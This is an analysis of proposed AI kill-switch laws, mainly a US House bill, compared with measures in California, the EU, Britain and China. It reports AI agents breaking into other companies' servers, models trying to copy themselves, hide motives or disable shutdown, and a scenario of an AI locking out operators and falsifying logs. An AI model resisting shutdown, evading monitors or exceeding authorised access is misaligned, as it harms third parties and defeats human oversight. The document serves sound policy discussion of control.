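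### What counts as an incident

A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
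- a "loss-of-control scenario".

Under the bill, a loss-of-control scenario is one in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples in the bill are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the scenario as a risky action that the developer didn't intend. The bill's definition is broader because it requires an unintended goal but no particular level of risk.

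In another respect, the definition is too narrow. Passive loss of control occurs when people hand over too many decisions to a system that pursues exactly the goal they gave it. The bill would cover this only if the system did enough unintended damage or hid something.

### Orders, appeals and fines

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to issue an order, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the sponsors' press release that the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The text instead requires the secretary to determine that an incident has already occurred, but it sets a lower bar for harm, since hiding one action from a monitor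 would be enough. Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (automatic records of its operation), warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would check compliance through audits, remote data or inspections. A thief or another agent could still copy the preserved weights.

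The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. DHS would have five days to decide, and if it didn't reply, the request would count as denied. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the law's other requirements and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, it would be about 15 percent of daily revenue. Such a company might find it cheaper to defy a short order than to comply, if it ignored the damage to its reputation. DHS would have to hold a hearing before fining anyone, but it could ask the Attorney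 General to sue if it thought a violation was about to happen.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass, he can reintroduce it, and he would have more influence because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

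### Would it have covered the OpenAI breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and they cite the breach as a reason for it. But the breach began inside a hacking test, and the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers deliberately provoke deception and sabotage in tests, and having to report every success would give them a reason to test less.

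A court could reasonably side with either DHS or OpenAI on whether the exclusion applied. DHS could argue that it didn't, because the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once the agents had got online. OpenAI could reply that its work was still "other structured testing", a phrase that the bill doesn't define or limit to controlled environments. DHS might then answer that an attack on another company's servers is outside any test, wherever the attack started.

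A second obstacle is that the company must offer the system to others. Broadband Breakfast, citing the news outlet Roll Call, says OpenAI had not released the model, but Lieu's office identifies it as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model was unreleased, OpenAI might have had no duty to report what the model did, even though the company earned far more than $500 million from other models.

If the bill did apply, OpenAI's reporting deadline would have depended on when it became aware of an incident. If that was around 26 May, when its staff noticed agents using the internet, the report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. DHS could then have ordered a pause. If it was only on 20 July, when the two companies worked out what had happened, the report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

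The Anthropic and Meta break-ins also happened during tests, so the bill might not have covered them either. Congress could fix this by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

### Kennedy's emergency button

Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to put a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead.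 Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

One senator's objection doesn't show the outcome of a full vote, but *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported the day before that senators expected none of the current AI bills to advance. Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill 5417, which is probably Kennedy's, among the recent kill-switch proposals. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman, introduced a House bill with the same title on 24 September, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch.

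Letting the company decide when to shut a system down keeps the government from misusing that power, but the company would also lose the most revenue from a shutdown.

### California, Europe, Britain and China

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a way to shut down a large model fully before they started training it. The shutdown would have had to cover both training and use, and developers would have had to write down in advance the conditions for ordering one. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model would also have had to be able to shut down a customer's computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The same objection applies to the $100 million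 threshold in Lieu's bill.

Newsom has since become more favourable to the idea. On 18 September 2026 he issued executive order N-9-26, which aims to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Two months later he published policy recommendations, which CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes as wide-ranging. The recommendations don't bind companies, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide whether to act on them. A power to halt dangerous releases would also do little about a model that escapes oversight before its release, as OpenAI's may have done.

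Congress might restrict what states can do. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A duty to maintain a shutdown capability doesn't obviously fall into any of these categories. Broadband Breakfast reports that a revised outline from one of the bill's sponsors would keep state laws that give more protection than the federal law. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum.

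The European Union has adopted a shutdown requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. Article 14 of its AI Act requires that the person overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The system must halt in a safe state, which matters for a machine that can't safely lose power. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Article 14 doesn't cover general-purpose models as such. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but taking it off the market doesn't necessarily stop it running inside the company.

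Hale (2026) reported in September, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that Britain's government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The argument in the headline is that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm a country that had switched off its own. A British switch couldn't stop a model in Virginia, but it could stop one in a British data centre, and the British government's own testers lost control of several agents in July 2026.

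A 2025 paper on emergency response to catastrophic AI risk proposes that China build on its existing disaster system, which has phases for prevention, warning, response and recovery. Under the researchers' proposal, which is not law, developers would test for dangerous capabilities and agree in advance what to do at each level of danger.

| Measure | Who decides to stop | Who does the stopping | Status in early December 2026 |
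|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | Commerce Department | The company | Used in June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS, or the company itself | The company | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September; introduced in the House on 24 September |
| California's SB 1047 | Developer, or the firm renting out computing power | The same company | Vetoed in 2024 |
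| California's order N-9-26 | Left to later legislation | Left to later legislation | Recommendations published in November |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Person overseeing the system | The same person | Adopted, but applies from December 2027 |
| UK | No new power | No new duty | Government rejected a kill switch in September |
| Proposal for China | Developers, following plans made in advance | Mainly developers | Research proposal |

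### Can the government be trusted with the switch?

Critics of Lieu's bill worry that officials would misuse it, and the Anthropic order gives them a recent example. The government maintained that the gap in the model's safeguards made a cyberweapon possible, while Anthropic called the gap narrow. Small Wars Journal (2026) concludes that no independent technical process existed to settle the dispute, and that the government used its power without a doctrine for when a shutdown is justified. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein found it ironic that, days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have such a power, with protection against arbitrary use.

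Lieu's office cites the same episode in support of the bill, because officials had to "awkwardly use an export law". A dedicated law would at least require a proportionate order and a report to Congress, and provide a route to court. But the bill doesn't require an independent finding that an incident occurred, and it sets no deadline for the report to Congress. It also sets no end date for the order, so DHS could leave a company's main product switched off for months while the case went through the courts. An order that expired after, say, a week unless officials renewed it with fresh evidence would be harder to abuse.

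Vagueness makes this problem worse. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill is fairly clear about who would use them, but its standard for when depends on terms such as "another high-stakes context" and the "intention" of an AI system, which specialists could dispute for years. An official who wanted to punish a company could probably find some concealed action or unintended goal in any widely used model.

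The bill also lets the government stop a company's business before hearing its side. US courts sometimes allow this in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately and let the owner seek a prompt review afterwards. The court relied partly on the law's specific standards for when a mine was dangerous enough to close. Clearer definitions would therefore make Lieu's bill easier to defend in court as well as harder to abuse.

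Companies might also claim that an order violates their freedom of speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines licences for models and secrecy rules for research rather than shutdown orders. It concludes that the First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs but doesn't rule out regulation. An order to stop a system because it sabotaged its own shutdown should be easier to justify than one based on what the system wrote.

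CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory switches would endanger critical infrastructure and weaken US leadership in AI. The comparison with the Clipper Chip, which had a government backdoor, is only partly fair. Under Lieu's bill, officials would send an order to the company and would have no key or access to the switch themselves. But hackers could still attack the company's shutdown controls, and a false shutdown could do serious damage if hospitals or power companies depended on the model. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, claiming that a kill switch would cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

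Supporters answer that a reliable way to stop AI would help companies sell it. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares the bill to the brakes that let people drive cars fast. This argument is plausible for customers who fear an uncontrolled agent, but less so for those who fear a sudden government shutdown. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll supports making companies keep a switch, but it doesn't show that voters want DHS to control it. Kennedy's bill would also require companies to keep one.

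Rep. Ted Lieu argued in August that Congress had to act soon because advanced closed-weight models, whose developers don't release the weights, were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill suits these models best, since an order to a developer can't recall weights it has already published.

### If the company has lost its own controls

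The *Washington Examiner* article opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI is attacking air traffic control and the electricity grid, and has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people in charge. Under Lieu's bill, DHS would order the company to shut the system down, but the company's staff would still be locked out. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* also raises doubt about whether a shutdown would work, noting that researchers have already caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch.

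The bill treats sabotage of a shutdown as an incident, but the only remedy it specifies is another order to the same company. Larger fines wouldn't help staff who are trying to obey and can't. DHS would also depend heavily on the company to learn of the problem, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident. If the system had falsified the company's logs, the company might never become aware of one. The company's confirmation of a shutdown could also rest on false readings, though an on-site inspection by DHS should reveal this.

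In the scenario from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm runs a hacking agent in a rented data centre. The firm probably earns less than $500 million from the model, so the bill wouldn't cover the firm. The data centre's owner could cut the power, but the bill doesn't cover a business that only rents out space and electricity. The bill might cover the developer, but the developer has no access to the servers.

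The switches in Kennedy's bill and Article 14 might not work if they depend on computers that the AI has taken over. SB 1047 would have reduced this risk by requiring companies that rent out computing power to have a second switch, controlled by their own staff with their own passwords. That switch wouldn't have helped if the developer owned its data centres, or if the agent needed much less computing power than SB 1047's threshold.

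DHS could correct part of this when it writes the rules for Lieu's bill. It could require a breaker that no account within the AI's reach can control, regular drills with an outside observer, and a permission to run that lapses unless someone outside the company renews it. It could also widen the definition of a covered company, though a court might reject a definition that included data-centre owners. But DHS would have only 90 days to issue the first rules, and its voluntary standards for shutting a system down wouldn't be due until 90 days after that.
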